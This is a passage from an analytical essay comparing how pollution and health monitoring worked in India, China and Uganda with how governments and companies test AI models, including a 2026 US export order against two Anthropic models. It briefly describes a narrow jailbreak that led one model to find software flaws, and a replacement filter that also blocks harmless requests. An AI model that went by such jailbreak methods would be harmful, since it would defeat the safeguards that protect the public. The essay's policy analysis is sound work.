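A good design can also fail to be adopted because the companies it would constrain don't want it. Industry in Gujarat sued unsuccessfully to abolish even the old audits. When the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former heads of the financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress left it out of the final law. Duflo and colleagues said they knew of no earlier reform that had fundamentally changed such auditors' incentives.

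### Local officials and automatic monitors in China

Local monitoring can also mean that local officials measure a problem their superiors hold them responsible for. China's central government ended that arrangement for air pollution by introducing automatic monitors in different cities on different days. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the change.

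This method is a *regression discontinuity*, not a randomised experiment. A city's air is unlikely to become much dirtier on the exact day that the monitors start working, so a sudden jump in the reported figures points to a change in the reporting. The researchers made 654 such comparisons.

Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of airborne particles, immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the monitors were right, the earlier figures had been about 26% too low. Greenstone and colleagues report that the underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the false figures had kept some people from protecting themselves.

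These results support central monitoring where local officials want to look good. They don't show that the central government had to be in control, because the reform changed the technology as well as the chain of command. Automatic monitors run by a university or an independent local body might have produced similar figures. A central government can also have its own reasons to hide bad news, and giving it control of the measurements would then only change who could falsify them.

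### Public complaints about Chinese factories

Citizens' complaints can reduce pollution even when the state already measures it. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) report a nationwide experiment on Chinese firms that had broken pollution standards. They randomly assigned firms to public complaints, made to the regulator through social media, or to private ones. The public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while the private ones led to smaller improvements.

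The difference was mostly in how much pressure the regulator felt. *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that more "likes" and "shares" on a complaint made regulators 40% more likely to reply in writing and 65% more likely to investigate on site. Buntaine and colleagues found signs that public complaints made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest over pollution. An official who wants to stay in control may therefore respond to public scrutiny if ignoring it looks more dangerous than responding.

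Regulators might also have moved their attention from other firms to those named in complaints, leaving total pollution unchanged. To check, the researchers varied the proportion of firms that received complaints in each prefecture. They found no sign that pollution rose at firms without complaints.

The complaints concerned firms that had already violated a standard, so the experiment tested whether citizens could get the government to act, not whether they could discover pollution that nobody had measured. The regulator also kept all the formal power to punish.

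### Villagers as monitors

*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2007) describes an experiment in 50 rural communities across nine districts of Uganda. The treated communities received figures comparing their clinic with other clinics and with the government's standard. Local organisations then held two rounds of village meetings to encourage people to monitor the staff. The 2009 version of the study reported that, a year later, people were using the clinics much more, fewer children were dying and children weighed more.

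Raffler, Posner and Parkerson later tested a similar programme in a much larger trial, also in Uganda. They found modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no reduction in child deaths. Clinics may have had less room to improve by then. The first trial covered only 50 communities, so its result may also have been partly luck. That trial alone is not enough reason to expect community monitoring to save lives.

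Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated trials in six countries in which communities monitored shared resources such as forests and water. On average, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource. These conditions favour local monitoring, because people can often see a felled tree or a low well and will suffer from the shortage themselves. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022), in *Social Media Engagement Increases Government Action, Decreases Pollution*, describe the wider evidence on public monitoring as mixed.

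None of these community trials had a group that received government inspections instead, so they can show whether local monitoring is better than the existing arrangements, but not whether it is better than central inspection. In Uganda, local monitoring wasn't entirely separate from central government, since J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda* lists the country's Ministry of Health among the partners.

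### Who sees, who punishes and who pays

A simple formula helps explain why the same kind of monitoring works in one place and fails in another:

expected penalty = chance that a monitor sees the offence × chance of an honest report × chance of punishment × size of the penalty.

Suppose the penalty for an offence is 100. Monitors see half of all offences and report 80% of those honestly, and the authorities punish one in ten of the offences reported. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 4. Inspecting everything would raise it to 8. Punishing half of the reported offences, without more inspection, would raise it to 20. This invented example shows why more inspection may achieve little if the authorities rarely punish reported offences.

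Local people can more easily see harms that happen to them, such as unpaid wages. They are less effective monitors when the evidence is buried under a road or when everyone can leave the work to someone else. Central inspectors can bring specialist equipment and reach places where the local elite controls the meetings.

The power to punish can come from voters as well as regulators. Indonesian auditors rarely sent anyone to court, but they could embarrass a village head just before an election. Chinese citizens couldn't fine a factory, so they needed a regulator willing to respond.

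Whether a monitor reports honestly depends heavily on who pays it and what it stands to lose. Gujarat's auditors needed the factories' business, while China's local officials wanted their cities to look clean. An AI testing agency could have a similar problem if its government was promoting a national AI company. Even if the company wasn't paying the agency, the agency wouldn't be independent of it, because the state would share the company's interests.

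Given the Indonesian and Chinese results, an official who says that state-run monitoring works better in a particular case may be right. But Gujarat's private auditors improved a great deal once they no longer depended on the factories, and comment forms delivered through schools may have rivalled government audits. The official's argument is convincing only if it compares state-run monitoring with alternatives as good as these.

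### Why AI is harder to monitor

Road engineers and pollution inspectors could check an official report against a direct measurement, by digging up the road or taking another sample from the chimney. AI testers have no equivalent measurement for a rare catastrophe. A second team can find out whether the first reported its score honestly, but both may miss the same dangerous ability. Repeat checks like those used in Gujarat would therefore be better at catching dishonest auditors than inadequate tests.

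Access also differs, since villagers could walk along their road but the public can't look inside a closed model. People can still notice some harms to themselves, such as bad advice from a chatbot, much as Javanese workers noticed missing wages. A hidden ability to help with a weapon is more like the missing rock, since few people could detect it and everyone would share the benefit of finding it. Even fairly distributed comment forms won't solve that problem.

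Repeat checks would also be harder to enforce on AI developers. Gujarat's regulator had the legal power to inspect and close factories, whereas a developer that works with UK AISI by agreement could refuse a second tester.

Random assignment may also be harder for AI. Dozens of audit firms were qualified to measure pollution at hundreds of similar factories, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and some tests need rare skills. A random choice could send auditors who lack those skills or keep picking the same few. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. Longer assignments would make sense for AI, but they would also give the auditor and developer more time to become too friendly.

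Finally, these experiments mostly tested ways to stop people doing something they knew was wrong. The village team knew how much it had stolen, so the threat of an audit could change its behaviour before any auditor arrived. Villages audited during construction did no better than those still waiting for an audit. An AI developer, by contrast, may not know what its model can do. The threat of an audit gives it a reason to look harder and to stop hiding bad results, but if nobody has a test that can find the danger, neither central inspectors nor local monitors can make the developer fix it.

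## State-run testing of AI models

China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all have public bodies that can examine AI models, but they divide the work with companies very differently. The table shows the arrangements as of December 2026.

| | Sets the test | Runs it | Sees the results | Can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Regulators and a state standards committee | Mostly the company, or a firm it hires | The company and the regulator; the public sees a list of registered services | The regulator |
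| EU | The developer, within legal duties; the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer; the Commission can also run an evaluation | The developer and the Commission | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but developers don't need its permission to launch |
| UK | UK AISI | UK AISI, if the developer agrees | UK AISI and the developer; the public gets a selection | Only the developer |
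| US | Federal agencies, partly in secret | Federal testers, if the developer agrees | The agencies; developers when the agencies choose to share | Nobody under the testing programme, though the government has used export controls |

China, the EU, Britain and the US have all taken less control over AI models than they could. China and the EU have a standing legal power to stop a model but leave most of the testing to companies. British and American officials test models themselves, but only with the developer's consent.

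### Company testing under state rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in China, but not to those that only develop models. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The filing works much like a licence, because officials review the application and can reject it.

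Chinese AI providers do much of the testing themselves, following detailed instructions. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, lets a provider assess itself or hire an outside firm. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

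The document lists 31 risks in five groups. One group of eight covers breaches of "core socialist values", which include calls to overthrow the state or divide the country, as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in services such as medicine. The document also tells providers to watch for more extreme dangers, such as models that deceive people or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these. China's compulsory tests therefore mostly cover what a chatbot says, whereas UK AISI tests what a model could help someone do.

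A government has an obvious reason to want such tests for political censorship, so they resemble the facial-recognition purchases more than the choice between two ways of preventing the same accident. An official who considers criticism of the state a serious harm would also consider suppressing it a gain in safety. The Chinese rules show a government using AI tests to control speech, but not whether it would prefer its own testers for a biological or cyber hazard.

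The EU's AI Act puts the main testing duties on developers too. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

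The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can also require changes, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can start an evaluation on its own initiative, or a panel of independent scientists can prompt one by sending it an alert.

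These powers could go largely unused if the Commission lacks the staff to exercise them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, judge that the Act's controls have a clear legal basis but depend on coordination, adequate staff and the completion of technical standards. The framework compares written policies and does not measure enforcement.

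### State testers who need permission

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements that let it test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, sometimes in classified facilities.

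CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It didn't list them, so outsiders can't tell how many models the figure covers, how thorough the tests were, or whether any changed a release. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI isn't independent of the industry, since its agreements are voluntary and it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

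CAISI is also much smaller than its British counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the UK's. The ratios differ largely because Associated Press counts CAISI's yearly $10 million, while Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

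That money may have paid for better testing. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. But developers choose what goes into these documents, and CAISI may have found problems that it reported only in private.

In June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the most important decisions about American testing to other agencies. It directed several departments to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which carries out electronic spying and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing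 it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using this part of it to create a licensing requirement.

The White House finished the detailed framework in August but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from across the administration would review a model, and during the review its developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September.

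Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a good reason to keep the benchmark secret: attackers could use it to improve their own systems. This reason doesn't extend to the whole framework, which the order didn't classify. Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration had no duty to share something with everyone just because it was unclassified. However, attackers would gain little from knowing the length of a review or the definition of a covered model. The White House seems to have withheld these details more out of a wish for discretion than a fear of leaks, although it may also have wanted room to negotiate with companies.

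The framework leaves out open-weight models, and neither fear nor a wish for control easily explains why. Their developers can't recall them, so testing before release matters more than it does for closed models. A government that wanted power over AI would presumably want to examine them too. Officials may have thought open models were too far behind to be dangerous, or may not have wanted to burden American companies competing with Chinese ones.

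### The order against Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the president's order ruled out a licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used a different law to require licences for two Anthropic models. Earlier in 2026, the company had limited its first Mythos model to selected users because the model was so good at finding software flaws. On 9 June it launched Fable 5, a public version with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted partners.

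SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order* cites an Axios report that officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing both models under export controls. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern.

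The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing both models. It didn't cover American users, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality as they logged on, so it disabled the models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

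Anthropic believed the order was a response to a jailbreak of Fable. By its account, the jailbreak mainly involved asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

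Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous help. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow one, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

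Access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 returned in stages. The government first let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of these organisations, including federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

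Fable 5 came back with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* traces the disputed technique to a report from Amazon and claims that the filter blocks it more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

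### Competing readings of the order

The government said it acted for national security, fearing that hostile users would get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 seriously challenges this explanation. If two models could do the same thing and the government restricted only one, something besides the hazard must have influenced its decision.

But the comparison covers only what one technique had produced so far. Fable shared the abilities of Mythos, so a better attempt to bypass its safeguards might have produced far more than a few minor flaws. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Officials could reasonably have worried about that, even if the demonstration was unimpressive.

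Other observers suspected political motives. Members of the administration had called Anthropic "woke", and the Defense Department had named it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. However, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic received an order rather than a request, but it had already refused a request, so a government concerned only with security might have acted as this one did.

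The government may also have wanted to keep a valuable tool in American hands. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the June executive order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. A ban on foreigners makes more sense for protecting an asset than for preventing jailbreaks, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. However, officials had no law that let them recall an unsafe model, and export controls may have been the quickest option available. The ban would then have covered foreigners because export law does, whatever officials feared.

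The settlement fits both readings. Anthropic added the filter, which addresses a safety concern, and promised to let federal authorities test future models before release, which gives the government more control. But the government had already helped to test Fable before its launch, so the promise changed less than it might seem. If CAISI found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the original danger was probably smaller than officials feared. The only account of that finding comes from Anthropic, which stood to benefit from it.

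The decision may not have had a single motive. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle between people with influence over the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access, while another official pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Each may have weighed safety and control differently, and the order may not have matched what any of them wanted.

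Whatever the motive, the episode gave the government more leverage over developers. American testers depend on developers for access, as governments depended on Apple and Google for contact-tracing apps. Developers can still legally refuse, but they now know the government can take their best product off the market in an evening. That is a particular worry for a company like Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

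### Fear of cyberattacks and the American turn

The Trump administration had previously preferred to leave AI companies alone. Fear of severe cyber harm could explain its sudden interest in testing, even if officials wanted no more control than before. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), drawing on the news agency AFP, named the apparent trigger as Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments, banks and utility companies.

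The June order's contents support this explanation. Its benchmark measures only cyber ability, and much of the rest of the order deals with repairing software and protecting hospitals, banks and utilities. Officials who wanted control for its own sake could have asked for much more, such as a review of chatbots' political opinions, which the administration had complained about.

ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) also gives Mythos as a likely cause, but notes that David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", had left in March and that Wiles and Bessent had taken a leading role in AI policy. The policy change could therefore reflect new leadership as well as a new danger. Part of the change also predated Mythos. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* links the May agreements to a pledge the administration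 had made the previous July.

Fear of a cyberattack explains when the government acted, and why it concentrated on hacking, better than it explains how the government treated its own testers. Frightened officials would want their best specialists to have enough money and a say in the decision, but CAISI had neither. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the shutdown, but that its findings had little influence on what happened. This suggests that the government centralised the power to act without linking its use to the test results.

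### Who controls the testers

CAISI spent much of 2026 under temporary or disputed leadership. Transformer reports that in April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reports that Raman, who ran the office that oversees CAISI, then also became CAISI's acting director. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

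At the end of September, the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, the order changed no statute and put no duties on private companies, so the new name gave the centre no new powers.

A change in who directs the centre's work could matter more. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings awkward for the technology industry. Others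 thought that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

This resembles the earlier example in which two departments could run the same test, and a minister's preference for one suggests a motive besides safety. But a White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor, and the Fable order supports that explanation. Testers who worked alongside the decision-makers might have been harder to ignore.

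Stopping publication is harder to defend on safety grounds. UK AISI withholds sensitive details and publishes the rest, so CAISI could have done the same. Withholding results protects officials from explaining why they overruled a test and companies from bad publicity. The decision could therefore reflect the government's interest in control, its friendliness to industry, or both.

Under the accord it signed with AI companies in September, the White House left some of the testing to outside auditors hired by the companies. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance a month later. A new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend a wider policy, according to TechRadar. Its work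 is supposed to include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

The administration therefore centralised decisions and information but left much of the inspection to others. A government can want strong control and still do this, just as Congress can when it relies on "fire alarms", meaning outside parties who report problems. Counting state-run tests could therefore understate how much the desire for control affects policy.

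### Proposals for a legal power to block releases

In its November 2026 report *Guardrails for Growth*, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed ending Britain's reliance on developers' goodwill. According to a summary from SCL, a British society for technology law, the committee found ten weaknesses in the existing system, including the lack of any legal right to examine models or stop unsafe ones. It also found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

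The committee wanted a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with power to make companies prove their safety claims to independent evaluators. The regulator would be able to pause risky training, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. UK AISI would supply the technical evidence, and ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk was acceptable.

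This would greatly increase state power but divide it among several bodies. UK AISI might also find it easier to keep developers' cooperation if another body issued the bans. But a regulator without its own testers would depend on UK AISI and outside evaluators to identify risks. Like the Ada Lovelace Institute, the committee was asking for powers that another body would hold.

In the United States, the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give more of the testing to one agency, the NSA. Developers would have to give it access to their most powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow its recommendations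 before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

Josh Gottheimer, one of the bill's two sponsors, argued that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument is stronger for classified weapons tests than for cyber tests, some of which private firms already run. The deadline limits the NSA's power, because the agency would lose its chance to object if it took too long.

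Neither proposal had been adopted. The British one came from a committee's report, which doesn't bind the government, and the American bill had only just gone to committees in the House of Representatives.

### Do more centralised states test more?

China probably examines the most AI services. By the end of March 2025, its internet regulator had listed 346 registered generative AI services, while CAISI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a Chinese registration may be for an ordinary chatbot that the company tested itself, while a CAISI evaluation may involve government specialists trying to get a model to break into a network. China's total is higher because its rules cover most chatbots that the public can use, whereas the American and British testers concentrate on a few frontier models.

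The power of a state also doesn't predict whether it tests for severe harm. UK AISI can't compel anyone, yet it publishes far more about dangerous capabilities than CAISI, which belongs to a government that shut down two models in June. The EU can compel access but expects developers to do most of the testing. With only four systems, we can't separate the effect of political centralisation from the effects of money, expertise or the number of AI companies in the country. China may also test for severe harm without publishing anything about it.

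Governments seem to choose what to test for according to their political priorities. Chinese tests cover political speech, and the American programme concentrates on national security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that the security emphasis was pushing aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The two governments differ over what counts as harm, and they would still differ if independent auditors did all the testing.

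In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) used data from more countries to study the related question of whether well-organised governments make AI failures less visible. The title refers to the ministers of imperial China, who gained power over emperors by controlling which documents reached them. Niu argues that modern administrations, especially those that use AI to sort and summarise information, can similarly handle failures internally so that the public never hears of them.

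The study covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measured visibility by whether a public database of AI incidents listed any for a country in a given year, and administrative capacity by a United Nations index of online government services. He compared each country with itself over time. A rise of 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a drop of about ten percentage points in the chance of any recorded incident the following year.

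That estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result, but it uses only 48 yearly observations from the six countries where the outcome changed during the period. The number of incidents per person showed no clear relationship with the index. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the yearly figures contain less information than they seem to.

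Niu calls the analysis a plausibility check and accepts that it can't distinguish a government that prevents AI failures from one that hides them, since both would have few recorded incidents. He cites Robodebt, an automated system in Australia that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, as evidence that serious harm can build up for years under a highly digital government. A single case shows that concealment is possible, but not how often it explains a low number of recorded incidents.

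*The Chancellor Trap* doesn't measure AI testing and includes no autocracies, so it can't show whether centralised states test more. Its argument does apply to CAISI's silence since June. CAISI may have found few problems, found many and kept them private, or done less testing, and the public record would look the same in each case.

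## What AI companies want from safety rules

AI companies may want control as much as governments do, but they gain different things from it. A company with control can choose its release date, withhold an awkward finding or decide which customers get its best model. Its preferences matter even when a government makes the final decision, because testers need its cooperation and officials often ask its advice.

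### Measures that suit the host

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dominate the market for the large models that other companies build products on, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). These customers pay for access to a model that usually stays on the developer's servers, which makes some safety measures very convenient for the developer.

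A company that hosts its own model can test it in-house, using staff who helped to train it, and monitor every customer's usage. It can also offer *vetted access*, where only approved customers get the most capable version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. All these measures are fairly cheap for the company (low C) and leave it in charge (high K). So a company that cared only about saving money might choose the same measures as one that wanted control.

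Outsiders would struggle to evaluate frontier models. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Most of the researchers who could evaluate these models work for the companies that build them. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas warns that soon only people with enough computing power will be able to do the research that holds these companies to account.

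In-house testing may therefore be better than outside testing, but partly because the companies have hired so many of the people who could do it elsewhere. Companies that can test well may also not report the results honestly. The factories in Gujarat could presumably have measured their own pollution accurately, yet most submitted audits that understated it.

Vetted access raises a competition problem. Ramzanali and Wheeler point out that model developers also build applications, so they compete with start-ups that depend on their models. A developer that refuses a start-up its best model on safety grounds may also be holding back a competitor, and the start-up cannot easily tell which reason mattered.

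Market concentration also makes state testing easier, because even a slow public body can keep up with a handful of developers, as Stein and colleagues observed. A market this concentrated favours measures controlled by companies or the state over measures that rely on many outsiders, even if nobody involved wants control for its own sake.

### Would costly rules hold back rivals?

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve an industry or other special interest instead of the public. It can produce a *regulatory moat*, a rule that protects established companies by making it expensive to compete with them. Some critics think the largest AI developers support costly central rules to gain this protection. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a polemic, accuses Anthropic of supporting compulsory safety audits for this purpose. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) is more measured,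 but notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require.

The argument assumes that a rule applies to small companies and costs them proportionately more than large ones. It also assumes that large companies gain more from their rivals' difficulties than they lose by complying, and that they support the rule for that reason.

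The assumption about cost is reasonable. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, 2% for one earning $500 million and 20% for one earning $50 million.

But the smallest companies often wouldn't have to pay. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require outside audits only from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, applies its strictest requirements only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Under limits like these, the company in the example that would have lost 20% of its revenue would pay nothing, and any moat would mainly hold back companies that were already large.

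A limit could instead be based on a model's abilities. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants rules to cover any model that does well enough on a set of benchmarks. A small company that built an excellent model cheaply would then face the full process despite its low revenue. Even a company that could afford the tests might have to wait for them. The commentator amuse warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a shortage of qualified assessors could keep a competitor off the market as effectively as a ban.

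Hassabis's proposal covers open-weight models, and developers would be expected to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. This would be particularly hard for developers of open-weight models, because they can't easily fix copies that people have already downloaded. The requirement would favour hosted models, but it also addresses a real difference in risk.

It is also unclear that large developers would gain more than they lost. Suppose a safety review delays a model by a month, and the model would have earned $100 million in that time. If compliance costs another $10 million, the rule costs the developer $110 million, and a company that cared only about profit should support it only if weaker competition is worth more than that. Most of the cost comes from the delay, which may be why companies that accept testing want it to be quick. Hassabis proposes a review of up to 30 days.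 Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the June order asked for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. That change suited the companies, but it doesn't prove that they lobbied for it.

Past behaviour gives little support to the argument that AI companies want safety rules as a moat against competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because of the risk of capture, yet it accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for moats in recent decades and have more often taken advantage of existing rules. It also expects pressure on the regulator from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, universities, doctors and media companies. A captured regulator might restrict AI to protect these groups, which would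 hurt the large developers as well.

### How companies influence the rules

Companies can try to influence rules publicly, by commenting on official proposals, or privately, in meetings with officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how public comments bring evidence to regulators, and cites Wei, Ezell and colleagues' (2024) study of regulatory capture in AI governance. The evidence in a comment is not a reliable measure of its influence, because a well-supported comment may change nothing and a company may be right about a technical point without citing anything.

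AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* classifies the ways the AI industry influences regulation. It recommends binding rules for contact between officials and industry, based on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Its list of methods is useful to anyone writing such rules, but it doesn't show how often the methods succeed.

AI companies have had unequal access to the White House's unpublished framework for testing models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials in August 2026 to discuss it, and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them while its competitors guess. Large developers could gain from this even if the rules cost almost nothing to follow.

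Companies can also influence a government that has no regulator. The June order against Fable 5 reportedly followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls this kind of reliance on unchecked corporate claims the definition of capture. His reasoning helps show that capture can begin before a regulator exists. He concludes that a new agency with proper safeguards would reduce the problem. However, an agency would also give companies a permanent target for lobbying.

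### Safety and predictability as reasons for support

A developer with a very dangerous model may support strict rules because it has seen what the model can do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company knew in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them. He feared that a law written too early would impose pointless work and miss the main dangers, so Anthropic backed laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. After Mythos showed how good a model could be at hacking, he called for binding rules.

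Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that the governor vetoed in 2024. A company may be right to object that a danger is not yet well enough understood, but the objection also postpones any restriction on that company, so one that simply wanted to avoid limits could raise it too.

His support for a power to block models is more informative because that power could hurt Anthropic. The essay appeared on 10 June, one day after Fable 5 launched and two days before the government stopped it. A developer that wanted only to burden its rivals could have asked for rules that require expensive paperwork but would never stop its own releases.

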